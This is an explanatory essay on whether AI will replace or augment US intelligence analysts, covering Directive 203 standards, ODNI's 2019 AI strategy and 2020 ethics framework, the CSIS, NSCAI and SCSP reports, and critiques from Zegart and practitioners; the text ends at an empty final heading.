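# Will AI replace or augment US intelligence analysts?

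## What intelligence analysts do, and official AI policy before ChatGPT

Intelligence analysts in the US government turn secret and public information into written judgments for policymakers. They work across the Intelligence Community, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees. The community has 18 organisations, according to ODNI's *Members of the IC*. The best known are the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Agencies already use AI to label satellite images and search large stores of data. Since 2019, officials, think tanks and former officers have disagreed about how much more of the work AI should take over, and whether it will replace analysts or assist them.

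Most of that argument concerns all-source analysts, who combine every kind of reporting, from intercepted calls to newspapers, into assessments for policymakers. Once reviewed, these assessments are called finished intelligence, as opposed to the raw reporting they draw on.

### One assessment, from question to briefing

Suppose an analyst covers the army of a country in a border dispute, and the White House wants to know whether that army will attack before winter.

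According to the National Academies' *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019), analysts start with a running list of what policymakers want to know and what the analysts themselves think matters, and they use it to tell collectors where the gaps are. Some of these questions are "puzzles", which have an answer that somebody already knows, such as where an armoured brigade is tonight. Others are "mysteries", such as whether the president will order an attack. That question may have no answer yet, because the president may not have decided, so analysts can only offer a forecast.

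Analysts next triage incoming reports, deciding which deserve attention. Far more arrive than one person can read, so analysts often filter by title or subject heading, which works poorly when reports are badly labelled. Even a narrow subject needs context. Road conditions or the date of a religious holiday can affect when a brigade moves, and a search for the brigade's name would miss both.

The analyst then reads what is left, compares notes with colleagues and checks whether each item is new, contradicts something else or seems too good to be true. One report often means little until it is combined with another. For example, news that a general travelled to a border town yesterday makes last week's rumour of a commanders' meeting more believable. According to the National Academies, analysts go back through these steps and skip some when time is short.

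The result is an analytic judgment, a conclusion about what the evidence means or what will happen. The army might be preparing an attack or holding an exercise, or the president might be bluffing. On a CIA podcast, Linda Weissgold, then the agency's head of analysis, repeated a common comparison of the work to a jigsaw with pieces missing, pieces from another puzzle mixed in and no picture on the box. Analysts test their arguments on colleagues and on the people who collected the information, in what Weissgold called "very strident debates".

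Drafting and review overlap with that debate. The analyst writes, coordinates the text with others who cover related subjects, and revises or defends it when editors push back. A former CIA analyst, in The Cipher Brief's *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*, called the writing and editing for that daily intelligence summary for the president "rigorous".

Someone then has to present the analysis to policymakers. Weissgold briefed George W. Bush six days a week, answering the first round of questions on the analysts' behalf and bringing back new ones. Weissgold summarized the craft as "you have to be able to explain why you think what you think". For example, a policymaker might object that a foreign leader had said the opposite in person, and the CIA would have to explain why the leader's account was probably untrue.

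The National Academies' *Integrating the Social and Behavioral Sciences (SBS) into the Design* (2019), a companion chapter by the same committee, imagines an AI system at each of these stages. The system would suggest questions, learn an analyst's search habits and recommend reports. It would propose hypotheses together with the analyst, look for evidence for and against them, and draft the report once the analyst had picked a working hypothesis. In the committee's comparison of human and machine roles, only the analyst revises and defends the report in response to edits. This was a design for the future, and the committee thought suitable autonomous systems might not exist yet. It also held that some analytic work could not be given to machines, above all judgment under high uncertainty and risk.

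### What Directive 203 asks of a judgment

Finished intelligence has to meet the official tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which cover sourcing, uncertainty and argument. Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine detailed standards, several of which govern how an analyst may phrase the answer about the border.

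Writing that the army "may" attack will not do. The directive ties words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst can have high confidence that an attack is very unlikely. Because readers easily confuse the two, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. So the assessment might say that an attack before winter is likely, and add in a new sentence that confidence is moderate because the news of fuel deliveries comes from a single source.

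The analyst must also distinguish evidence from assumptions. If a judgment assumes that the president controls the army, the analyst should say so and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. The analyst should weigh plausible alternatives, such as the exercise or the bluff, and name signs that would change the judgment, such as the arrival of field hospitals. Readers should also be told whether the judgment has changed since the last assessment. Products "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong. The remaining standards concern relevance to the reader, clear argument and useful graphics. Agencies review their own products against the list, and ODNI evaluates hundreds more from across the Community.

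The directive has no rule about AI. Most of the nine standards describe the document rather than its author, so a reviewer could apply them to a machine's draft as easily as to a person's. Statements of confidence are harder to carry over because the directive treats confidence as the analyst's own, so a draft that reports "moderate confidence" needs a person who holds that confidence. In *The Intelligence Edge*, the technology task force of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly warned that analysts could not use machine-generated analysis if they could not follow the logic behind it.

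### Tasks, judgments and jobs

Augmentation means that AI does some of an analyst's tasks while a person still makes the judgment and is accountable for it. Replacement can mean that AI makes the judgment without an analyst, or that agencies employ fewer analysts because AI does their work. Either kind of replacement can happen without the other, so it helps to ask separately whether AI takes over tasks, whether it makes judgments, and whether it removes jobs.

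Software that ranks the overnight reports takes over a task. The analyst still makes the judgment about the border, but the ranking can affect it, since the report ranked last might have changed the analyst's mind. Software that sent out routine warnings with no human review would be making judgments, yet the agency might keep every analyst and move them to harder subjects. An agency could also insist that a person make every judgment but leave posts empty because each remaining analyst now covers twice as much. When CSIS suggested that machines might "substitute for analysts" in long-range forecasting, where the agencies' record is mixed, it was proposing that machines make those judgments, which leaves open how many analysts the agencies would then employ.

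In 2019 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that AI could save an all-source analyst up to 364 hours a year, a figure that has often been repeated. That is seven hours a week, or 17.5% of a full-time year of 2,080 hours (52 forty-hour weeks). In an office of 100 analysts, the saving would be up to 36,400 hours, the equivalent of 17.5 full-time posts, so it is easy to confuse time saved on tasks with jobs replaced.

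Managers decide how to use those hours. They can keep all 100 people and produce more, or produce the same amount with 82 or 83. Deloitte expected them to keep everyone, reasoning that "there is always another problem that demands attention". In its model, analysts spent up to 58% more time collaborating with others and up to 39% more advising decision-makers.

The argument is strong for some kinds of work. In 2017 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, estimated that processing all of it would take more than 8 million analysts by 2037. The agency was never going to hire that many people, so a machine that works through the backlog takes no one's job. It is less clear that demand for finished assessments would grow as much if they became easier to produce. A president has limited time to read each morning, and budgets limit staff however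 much data goes unread.

The 364 hours also came from a model, not from timing analysts with and without AI. Deloitte began with the Labor Department's occupational data, which for intelligence analysts rested on very few survey responses, and filled the gaps with data on similar occupations such as police investigators. It then assigned each task a rough level of effort and used an algorithm to score how easily the task could be automated, based on how much social skill, creativity and perception or manipulation it needed. Deloitte wrote "as much as", so the figure is an upper estimate, and it warned that AI could take more time than it saved, citing electronic records that lengthened doctors' paperwork. *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR*, a CSIS brief by Emily Harding that Amazon Web Services supported, later repeated the figure with the qualifier "by some estimates" but added no new evidence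 for it.

### The 2019 strategy

In 2018 La'Naia Jones, the Intelligence Community's deputy chief information officer, described a review of routine functions that analysts and others had done by hand. Nextgov's *3 Ways Intelligence Agencies Are Using AI* (2018) quoted the purpose as "to free them up to perform more intelligence". C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019) reported that the Community's full AI strategy, Augmenting Intelligence using Machines (AIM), came out on 16 January 2019.

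The case for it in ODNI's *The AIM Initiative* is mostly about volume. Data was growing exponentially and the workforce was not, while Russia and China were investing heavily in AI of their own. The strategy's stated aim was a lasting information advantage over such rivals, through quick adoption of AI, automation and what it called augmentation. It set out four investment objectives:

- **Immediate and ongoing:** build the digital infrastructure and shared data that AI depends on, and study how adversaries use AI.
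- **Short term:** adopt the best commercial and open-source "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for a single purpose, such as recognising objects in images.
- **Medium term:** invest in AI that combines several kinds of data, such as audio and imagery, and in assurance, the work of finding out how AI systems fail and whether people can rely on them.
- **Long term:** fund basic research on "sense-making", so that people and machines could share a model of a complicated situation.

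The objectives are ordered from basic infrastructure towards the core of an analyst's job. Early purchases would label images and translate text. Only the last objective comes close to judgments such as whether an army is about to attack, and ODNI expected it to require research that neither industry nor government had yet planned to fund.

The strategy's language about analysts is mainly reassuring. It describes fully automating "well-defined processes" and augmenting analysts' powers of reasoning. Its glossary contrasts augmentation, "designed with humans as central", with autonomous systems, which "aim to replace human activity". But the entry for autonomous systems adds that AIM is "especially focused" on ones that perform complex reasoning tasks, which is in tension with the strategy's title. The workforce chapter covers recruiting, retraining and keeping people with AI skills. Not everyone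 would have to learn to code, but everyone would have to understand how AI fits into the new workflow. The chapter sets no target for increasing or reducing the number of analysts.

The AIM strategy is evidence of what leaders intended and of what they wanted to tell their staff. ODNI listed the workforce among the first audiences it would explain AIM to, and "augmenting" is an easier word for employees to hear than "automating". But the strategy also gives technical reasons for keeping people involved. Very small changes to an image can fool a classifier, and there was "very little theory" to predict when machine-learning systems would fail.

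### The 2020 ethics principles

Eighteen months later, on 23 July 2020, ODNI addressed who should be responsible for what these systems produce by announcing six principles and a longer practical guide (*Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework*, 2020). The principles cover respect for the law, transparency and accountability, objectivity, human-centred use, security, and grounding in science.

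The human-centred principle in ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* commits agencies to "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment", especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. This emphasis leaves open how much human judgment is needed in other analytic work, where a mistaken forecast about a foreign army, for example, could be disastrous without affecting any American's constitutional rights.

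The practical guide, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), consists largely of questions for the people who build, buy and use AI. Staff are to decide where and how much to involve a human based on the assessed risk. They are to ask "at what points, if any" the decision process requires a person, and whether that person should step in before the results are used in analysis or only before they are put to other uses. They must also establish who the accountable human is, whether that person knows it, and what qualifications the role needs. Another question for staff is whether adding a human might introduce biases.

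The framework's section on explainability returns to Directive 203. Users should check whether the AI's explanation of its results conforms to the directive, decide how to mark outputs as machine-made, and consider what they would answer if a policymaker asked, "How do you know this?" That is close to Weissgold's test for a human analyst. But a person can answer for a judgment without having formed it, and someone who signed off dozens of machine-written assessments a day could be the accountable human for all of them. The framework covers what that person needs to know to judge the AI's reliability, but sets no minimum for how much of the reasoning has to be their own.

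## The published case for adopting AI faster

In 2020, the year ODNI published its ethics principles, people outside government, many of them former intelligence officials, began to argue in print that the agencies were adopting AI too slowly. They shared the concerns about data and foreign rivals in the 2019 strategy, but agreed less about how much of an analyst's work machines should do.

### Vinci and the CSIS task force

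Anthony Vinci, a former chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, made the most sweeping prediction. In "The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs" (*Foreign Affairs*, August 2020), he expected machines to do more than collect and analyse information. They would also use intelligence to make decisions and become targets for other machines to spy on. That could change analysts' work more than automated drafting would, because a program that reroutes a ship after a warning can do so without a written assessment from a person or a machine. Vinci returned to the subject in a later book, *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*.

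The CSIS task force went through the analyst's job in much more detail, first in CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, an October 2020 brief by its research director, Brian Katz, and then in its final report, CSIS's *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021). Together they divide the work roughly like this:

| Stage | AI | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Ranks and summarises reports, and recommends others based on past searches | Sets the priorities |
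| Search and filing | Finds people, places and events across databases, and files the results | Frames the question |
| Detection | Learns what is routine and flags departures from it | Chooses the tripwires and interprets the alerts |
| Routine updates | Drafts summaries from news and other public sources | Corrects them and adds context |
| Long-range forecasting | Produces forecasts, possibly in place of analysts | Adds historical and secret knowledge |
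| Testing an argument | Finds contrary reports and suggests rival explanations | Answers them |
| Briefing | Assembles a reading list for each policymaker | Decides what the policymaker sees |

Some of this work was already close to clerical. Katz wrote that analysts produced daily updates on conflict zones that only summarised the media and other public sources, because secret reporting arrived too late. Other proposals would add to analysts' work, such as the final report's suggestion that managers could require them to respond to a machine-generated counter-argument before sending a draft for review.

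CSIS mainly distinguished between identifying what is happening and explaining why. In the border dispute, AI could detect that fuel trucks had moved and draft the morning's update, while a person would explain why the president might want a war and what it would mean for the United States. CSIS wrote in its final report that AI "neither can nor should" automate or replace the analyst's role.

CSIS said more about why AI cannot replace analysts than about why it should not. It argued that much of strategic analysis was too hard to define for a computer to model, that AI failed in strange ways when conditions changed slightly, and that many systems could not show their reasoning. Those were the limits in 2020, before ChatGPT, and Katz expected AI to get better at explaining motives. One of the task force's reasons for keeping people would still apply after such improvements. If software chose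 each policymaker's reading based on past preferences, it might deliver only analysis that supported the policy they already favoured, so CSIS wanted analysts to keep control of the selection.

The task force also proposed that agencies run forecasting tournaments between people, AI models and combinations of the two, with one team restricted to public information. The tournaments would test whether AI should make some judgments.

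The task force also worried about commercial competition. It expected private firms with good public data and AI to cover current events as well as the agencies did, but faster and more cheaply. If they did, an office that mostly wrote current updates would lose its purpose even if it never bought any AI. CSIS concluded that analysts should focus more on motives, outlook and implications, where secret reporting and long experience still gave them an advantage.

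### The commission's goals for 2025 and 2030

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the 2019 defence authorisation act. In March 2021, NSCAI published *The Final Report*, which summarises its intelligence chapter with the claim that intelligence will benefit from rapid adoption of AI "more than any other national security mission."

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) argues in Chapter 5 that sensors were multiplying and that the volume, speed and variety of their data threatened to overwhelm analysts. AI could search all of it and find correlations between, say, satellite images, intercepted signals and economic figures. The commissioners considered combining such different sources the most important benefit. They gave a more emotive reason in the introduction, that a machine might "connect the dots before the next attack" when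 people had missed the pattern.

The chapter does not compare intelligence with logistics, cyber defence or any other mission, so the claim that intelligence would gain most is the commissioners' opinion. Their example of successful prediction comes from the pandemic, when US Northern Command and its partners built models from dozens of data sets to identify COVID-19 hotspots and match supplies to demand. Infections and ventilators can be counted, and a wrong forecast shows up within weeks. A foreign president's intention to attack is much harder to observe, and there are few similar cases for a model to learn from.

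The commission wanted the Intelligence Community to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with staff who had basic digital skills and the software and infrastructure to use AI at every stage of their work. The final report kept this target, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). The draft proposed reaching it through a senior council at ODNI that would weigh the risks of new technology against the drawbacks of going without it, and a chief technology officer with power to set common standards. By 2030, "continually-learning analytic engines" would process a constant stream of intelligence from every kind of source, and people working with machines would reach insights that people could not reach alone.

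VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* oversimplified the 2030 goal as a recommendation to "fully automate many tasks by 2030". The draft chapter contains no list of tasks to automate fully. Under the draft, agencies would start automating every stage immediately, "to the greatest extent possible", and run all available information through AI before an analyst reviewed it. An analyst would still review the information but, as with ranked overnight reports, the software could influence what the analyst noticed.

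The commission also wanted every finished assessment to come with a second version that other agencies' computers could take in "without manual intervention". Analysts would still write or approve the original. But if an assessment called an attack likely based on a single source, several other systems might build on that judgment before anyone questioned the source. The draft acknowledged that distribution at machine speed would require "an entirely different approach" to creating and reviewing finished intelligence, but did not describe one.

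The draft predicted that the ratio of human-led to machine-led analysis would "tip more heavily toward machines" as analysts came to trust AI. It also recommended that agencies decide deliberately when a person or a machine should act alone. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* uses gentler language, calling for teams in which AI would "augment human judgment." The two positions are compatible if machines do most of the analysis and people make the final judgments, although that would stretch the meaning of augmentation.

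The chapter calls for more technically skilled analysts to study foreign science and for faster security clearances to bring them in, and it does not mention cutting jobs. So the commission expected machines to take over a growing share of the analysis while the agencies kept recruiting.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission finished its work in October 2021. Schmidt, its chair and a former chief executive of Google, then backed the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that continued the commission's work. SCSP (2022) gave four reasons for reforming intelligence: rivalry with China, new demands for economic and technological intelligence, disinformation, and new tools including AI.

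After ChatGPT, generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, became the top priority for adoption. In *Intelligence Innovation*, SCSP's April 2024 report, Usher, Kurata and colleagues urged the agencies to scale it up rapidly in collection, analysis, production, distribution and evaluation. They wrote that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, could "automate discovery and analysis" once adapted with the agencies' own data. That phrase covers analysis in general, whereas CSIS had wanted machines to perform only certain kinds, but SCSP's examples are more modest. In planning, for instance, SCSP wanted language models to update collectors' instructions on what to look for after new findings or requests from policymakers, and to give collectors quick feedback on their sources.

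SCSP expected these systems to let the Intelligence Community cover more issues in greater depth. Like Deloitte, then, it assumed that agencies would spend the time saved on more analysis.

Later that year, SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) held workshops in Washington and Canberra for technologists, intelligence officials and defence officials. Their report, *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), found that some managers of analysts had banned generative AI or severely limited it. The managers worried about its technical flaws and the lack of clear legal and policy guidance, and some doubted that it added much to the work of a highly trained specialist. SCSP and ASPI called the concerns about flaws and guidance "well-founded at present", but argued that language models could revolutionise all-source analysis.

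The words "at present" limit the concession to the systems of 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens the technical objections. But managers who had no legal guidance on using the earlier systems would still have none with better models.

SCSP has also argued that delay is dangerous. Its *AI+ Intelligence* claimed that the operational risk of not using AI "outweighs the security risk of using AI." This is plausible for translating a backlog of intercepts that nobody would otherwise read. It is less obvious for a warning of war, where an error could do more harm than a late report, and SCSP's statement does not distinguish between the two. By January 2025, SCSP's language had come close to Vinci's. Its *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) called for a "Revolution in Intelligence Affairs" and linked to the 2020 article.

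### A separate agency for open sources

Open-source intelligence comes from publicly or commercially available information, such as news, company records, social media and satellite images. When the CSIS task force reported in 2021, the government's Open Source Center was part of one CIA directorate. None of the commissioners thought it belonged there.

AI strengthened the case for moving open-source intelligence into its own agency. There is far too much public data for people to read, and because it is unclassified, staff can process it with commercial AI in an ordinary cloud service. Tools that work on secret data need secure networks, and only people with clearances can label the examples that train them. CSIS therefore saw an open-source agency as a place to test AI before introducing it to classified work. The agency could open offices near technology companies and employ recruits during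 the sometimes very long wait for their clearances. It could also build assessments jointly with allies and write for readers who lack clearances, from local police to companies under cyberattack.

The task force still could not agree on where to put an open-source organisation. An independent agency could do most of these jobs, but Congress would have to create it almost from scratch, and it might struggle in a culture where secret information is valued more highly. The State Department already relies heavily on unclassified information, but a centre there would be cut off from the agencies' daily work. ODNI could serve every agency equally, but it exists to coordinate the others, not to run a large collection and analysis centre. In the end, CSIS recommended a study. In its draft, NSCAI asked only for a "coordinated and federated approach" to open sources and did not mention a new agency.

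In 2022 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) called for a dedicated open-source intelligence organisation built around technology, and in 2024 Usher and colleagues repeated the call. As an interim step, they proposed a public-private partnership that would let the agencies use data and tools companies had already developed. This would be quicker than creating an agency, but it would also make the government more dependent on commercial vendors.

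Probably the most serious objection is that a separate open-source agency would work apart from secret reporting. Suppose its analysts see soldiers' families leaving a border town and conclude that an attack is near, while an intercept shows that the army ordered the move to deceive foreign observers. The agency might publish the wrong conclusion. CSIS proposed that analysts with clearances check major open-source findings against secret ones. That would catch some errors but bring back some of the delay and secrecy the agency was meant to avoid.

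Duplication is a harder objection to answer because the reformers wanted open sources used both by a central agency and by analysts elsewhere. CSIS asked every analytic office to treat them as basic evidence, so a CIA analyst and an open-source analyst could end up reading the same newspapers about the same army. A central agency could still save money by buying data and building tools once for everyone. The CIA's staff, contacts and archives would be expensive to rebuild elsewhere, but leaving them where they are keeps open-source work under an agency whose main business is secrets.

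The new agency would also raise a privacy problem, because public and commercial data includes a great deal about Americans, and AI makes it much easier to connect one person's posts, purchases and movements. CSIS imagined the agency speaking directly to the American public, which would be hard to reconcile with holding so much information about them. Supporters could reply that existing agencies already buy and search such data, and that Congress would find one agency easier to supervise than many. But this reply depends on the other agencies giving up their own collections, and CSIS wanted them to use open sources more.

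The proposal has not become law. As of 2026, none of the Intelligence Community's 18 members is an open-source agency, and the CIA has built its own AI tool for open-source material.

### How far the data argument goes

Nearly all these reports begin with the growth of data, and their figures need checking. Usher and colleagues wrote that the world was expected to create 120 petabytes of data in 2023 and over 180 zettabytes by 2025. A petabyte is a millionth of a zettabyte, so that would be a 1.5-million-fold increase in two years. They almost certainly meant 120 zettabytes, an increase of about 50%. They also conceded that the agencies neither track all this data nor need to. Most of it is irrelevant to any intelligence question, so the useful measure would be how much relevant material goes unread.

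The argument for automated triage is strong. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a day, 20 of them are relevant to the border dispute an analyst covers, and the analyst can read 200. An analyst who picked reports at random would find one relevant report every two or three days. Software that catches 95% of the relevant reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would pass on 19 relevant reports and 499 irrelevant ones. If the analyst read 200 of those 518 at random, about seven would be relevant. These numbers are invented, and real analysts search better than chance, but software can still help even when it raises many false alarms.

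The calculation does not justify letting the software decide whether the army will attack. After the seven reports are found, somebody must still work out whether they show an invasion, an exercise or a bluff. Having more data makes that harder only if the missing evidence is somewhere in the data, and it won't be there if the president has not yet decided. *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes the agencies as limited by what they can "prioritize, interpret, and act on in time to matter." Better sorting directly helps only with prioritizing.

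The volume of reports or a lack of time could still push agencies towards automating judgments. CSIS warned that analysts might be overwhelmed even after AI had filtered and summarised their reports, and in a missile attack there may be no time for a person to weigh the evidence. But for most finished intelligence, automating judgment is justified only if there is evidence that machines judge at least as accurately as analysts. The proposed tournaments would have tested this.

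Competition with China is a reason to adopt AI faster, but it doesn't determine which tasks to automate, and it can also be a reason for caution. NSCAI's draft warned that adversaries with AI could make the Intelligence Community more vulnerable to deception, and Katz described how they might plant false data to mislead its models. Adversaries would have more to gain from such deception if an agency let machines make more of its judgments.

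### Shared authors and sponsors

The reports also agree partly because some of the same people produced them. Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair (Schmidt and Work, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*). NSCAI's *Staff List* names Ylli Bajraktari as executive director. All three appear among SCSP's leaders in its April 2024 report, and SCSP described its work as building on the commission's. Axios' *"Top secret" is no longer the key to good intel* (2024) called SCSP "Eric Schmidt-backed".

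The CSIS task force was more separate, but not entirely. Jason Matheny served on both the task force and the commission, whose draft cites the CSIS report for examples of how to use AI. Three other task force members, Michael Allen, Robert Cardillo and Amy Zegart, later advised SCSP. Writing for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Zegart has called for AI that augments human capabilities, so the shared membership did not commit everyone to a machine-led future. Avril Haines co-chaired the task force until July 2020 and became Director of National Intelligence in January 2021. That same month, the task force's final report addressed its main recommendations to the Director.

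Some of those involved had money at stake. The task force's four sponsors included Booz Allen Hamilton, a large intelligence contractor, and Rebellion Defense, which sells defence software. The commission's members included Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, and Andrew Jassy, who then ran Amazon Web Services, the supplier of the CIA's cloud. VentureBeat reported that two commissioners abstained on other chapters over perceived conflicts of interest. These interests do not make the recommendations wrong, and people who have run agencies and technology companies know things that outsiders do not. But SCSP adds little independent support when it repeats the commission's case for speed. The analysts whose work would change had no comparable platform.

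## What analysts, former officials and researchers say

Analysts have published their views in smaller outlets, including the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* and trade news sites. Most of what they and former officials publish there is individual testimony, such as a webinar talk by a retired head of analysis or an essay by a serving analyst. It is good evidence of how people do the work and what worries them, but weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

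### "Never" and "obsolete"

After ChatGPT appeared, Linda Weissgold, who had just retired as the CIA's head of analysis after 37 years at the agency, told a webinar that AI would never replace human analysts. According to Breaking Defense, she still considered AI useful and said it was already finding relevant reports that analysts had missed, alerting them to events while they were away from their desks, and plotting military units and fighting on maps.

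Weissgold also wanted AI to go well beyond clerical work, such as by telling an analyst that something had happened for the first time, or that it only ever happened when another event did. If software detected that a general visits the border only before an exercise, it would supply a good part of the argument that no attack is coming. So Weissgold's "never" applies to the analyst's job as a whole, and doesn't rule out machines taking over many of its tasks.

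A harsher forecast appeared in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, before ChatGPT was released. It said AI would probably replace analysts who mainly sift data, by editing spreadsheets and writing situation reports, "in the next few years". The article said analysts who did higher-level thinking were safe because such thinking was in "the uniquely human realm of cognition".

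Other practitioners think the agencies face a greater risk from failing to change. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a September 2026 essay for *Studies in Intelligence*, former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier argued that generative AI was increasing the pressure for radical change in how agencies meet their customers' demands. Schlickenmaier proposed new investments and policies, and warned that without change the Intelligence Community could be "obsolete before it knows it". The CSIS task force had raised a similar worry about private competitors.

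*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in the same journal, proposed a three-phase move to human-machine teaming, a planned division of work between analysts and AI systems. Collection, analysis and distribution would happen at the same time instead of in sequence. This would change analysts' daily work far more than a tool that recommends reports, but the plan still depends on human expertise. Practitioners who want radical change do not necessarily want to remove analysts.

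### Zegart on too little AI and too much

Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist and former National Security Council staff member, warned in a 2021 policy brief, *The Moment of Reckoning*, that the Intelligence Community risked failure if it could not adopt AI and other new technologies. But she saw the promise of AI in "augmenting human intelligence collectors and analysts, not replacing them".

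The brief's best evidence is a Stanford study in which an algorithm counted trucks crossing from China to North Korea on hundreds of satellite images. It was as accurate as an experienced analyst and 225 times faster. Zegart also expected AI to find patterns in the enormous volume of public data and to map who knows whom, which would help officers choose people to recruit as sources.

Zegart argued that automating such tasks would leave analysts more time for "higher-level thinking that only humans can perform", such as considering alternative hypotheses. The CSIS task force, however, already expected software to suggest rival explanations, and a chatbot can now list half a dozen reasons why an army might move towards a border, although deciding which one is right is much harder.

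Zegart wrote that secrets would remain vital for understanding foreign leaders' intentions, such as what Kim Jong-un means to do. This is a reason to keep collecting secrets, but not necessarily to have people interpret them, since an agency could give the same intercepts to a machine.

By November 2023 the political scientist Amy Zegart was also worried that analysts would depend too much on AI. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Amy Zegart* (2023), she called both "not enough AI" and "too much AI" problems, and thought the second had received too little attention. She said analysts who depended on AI might give too much weight to what they could count, when things that are hard to count, such as an army's morale, a regime's corruption or a leader's mood on a given day, can decide what happens next. She added that AI helps little when the future does not resemble the past, and that people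 sometimes avert a catastrophe by breaking a rule that a machine would follow.

These were mostly additions to the 2021 position. Zegart still thought analysts had more data than they could handle and wanted AI to augment them. But in the interview she was franker about what adoption involves, describing technology that "removes human analysis altogether" from some tasks, a prospect many people in the agencies found unsettling.

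### Scarce evidence and planted evidence

The evidence about an army's morale in a border dispute might be a few remarks from one source with a grudge against the army, and a deserter's account that contradicts them. Zegart objects that AI handles this sort of material badly because it works best with numbers.

That was truer of older statistical systems than of language models, which can read the deserter's account and compare it with the source's remarks, so this part of the objection is already weakening. Evidence will still be scarce, and neither a model nor a human analyst can extract from a few remarks something that isn't in them. Scarce evidence is a reason for low confidence whoever makes the judgment. It favours a person only when that person has knowledge the model lacks, perhaps from having met the source or lived in the country, and agencies could write some of that knowledge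 down.

The same reply partly applies to Zegart's point about sudden change. Analysts also reason from precedent and have missed coups and invasions that broke with it. Her point supports leaving these judgments to people only if people handle unprecedented events better than machines do, and the interview includes no comparison of the two.

Planted evidence is a longer-lasting problem. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, advises the CIA officers who recruit and run human sources to watch for fabricators who use AI. A fabricator who once might have forged a single document can now produce the minutes of a meeting, a photograph of it and private messages complaining about it, all consistent with one another, so an analyst looking for corroboration would find it in the other forgeries.

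Better models should catch more forgeries, but forgers will have better models too. The danger is a reason not to depend on a single system, but it does not by itself favour human judgment, because people are also easy to deceive. If every office used the same model, an adversary who learned how to fool it could mislead them all at once, whereas ten analysts are less likely to fall for the same trick. Agencies could reduce the risk by using several different models and having some analysts work from the original reports.

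### Summaries that read well and are wrong

Several years before ChatGPT, ODNI sponsored a public competition to see how well an algorithm could imitate analysts' reports. Breaking Defense wrote that the best entry, by a French programmer, "looked good but didn't make all that much sense". ODNI called the results "highly encouraging". Language models have since become much more coherent, but a false sentence in a good summary still looks like the true ones around it.

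Weissgold complained that it was unclear what information a generative system was searching, or what biases its programmers had built in. An agency can partly address the first problem by restricting the system to a known collection of reports and requiring every sentence to link to one of them. The link gives analysts a place to start checking, but the report may not support the sentence, and links don't reveal biases from training.

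Falling error rates help too, but they make checking more tedious. Suppose a system writes 1,000 sentences a day for an office and a reviewer checks 50 of them. If 2% are false, the office receives 20 false sentences a day and the reviewer finds one on average. If 0.1% are false, the office receives only one a day, but the reviewer's sample contains no errors about 95% of the time. After a few weeks of finding almost nothing, many reviewers would stop looking carefully.

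Analysts also misread reports and leave things out, so the fair comparison is between the machine's mistakes and theirs. This objection would be much weaker if a system made fewer errors than analysts do, and none much worse than theirs. It depends more on the quality of current models than the sceptics' other arguments do.

### Analysts who stop thinking for themselves

Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, wrote *Judgment Under Tempo*, another September 2026 essay for *Studies in Intelligence*. Edmondson argued that platforms which reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make it harder for analysts to sustain deeper understanding and to practise restraint, which includes not claiming more than they know. These effects are unintended, and the pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error".

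The argument concerns digital systems in general, but generative AI could add to the problem. Suppose a system offers three explanations for the army's movements, ranked by likelihood. The analyst edits the wording, swaps the second and third, and approves the result. The analyst appears to have considered alternatives and reached a judgment, but might have thought of a fourth explanation without seeing those three first.

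Zegart argued in 2021 that automation gives analysts more time to think, though managers may fill that time with other work. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that finished reports leave out most of the work behind them, including the hypotheses an analyst considered and the biases the analyst saw in the sources. It suggests that analysts could use well-designed AI tools to record each of those steps, and that policymakers would then receive a searchable, "auditable log" of the reasoning instead of a short summary. Colleagues could also use the log to see where the reasoning was weak.

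But AI could also write the log. An agency might then have a full record of alternatives weighed and assumptions tested when no person had done either. It could guard against this simply by having analysts write down their first view before they see the AI's output, so that a reviewer could tell what each contributed.

Better models would probably make this problem worse, because analysts have much less reason to check a system that is wrong twice a year than one that is wrong every day. The objection would hold unless the system became so accurate that the analyst's own view added nothing, in which case the argument for augmentation would also be in doubt. Edmondson's claim is hard to test, though, because an office with no visible errors might be healthy or slowly declining. Managers could look for decline by occasionally having analysts work a problem without the system and checking whether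 their judgments had worsened.

### How analysts learn

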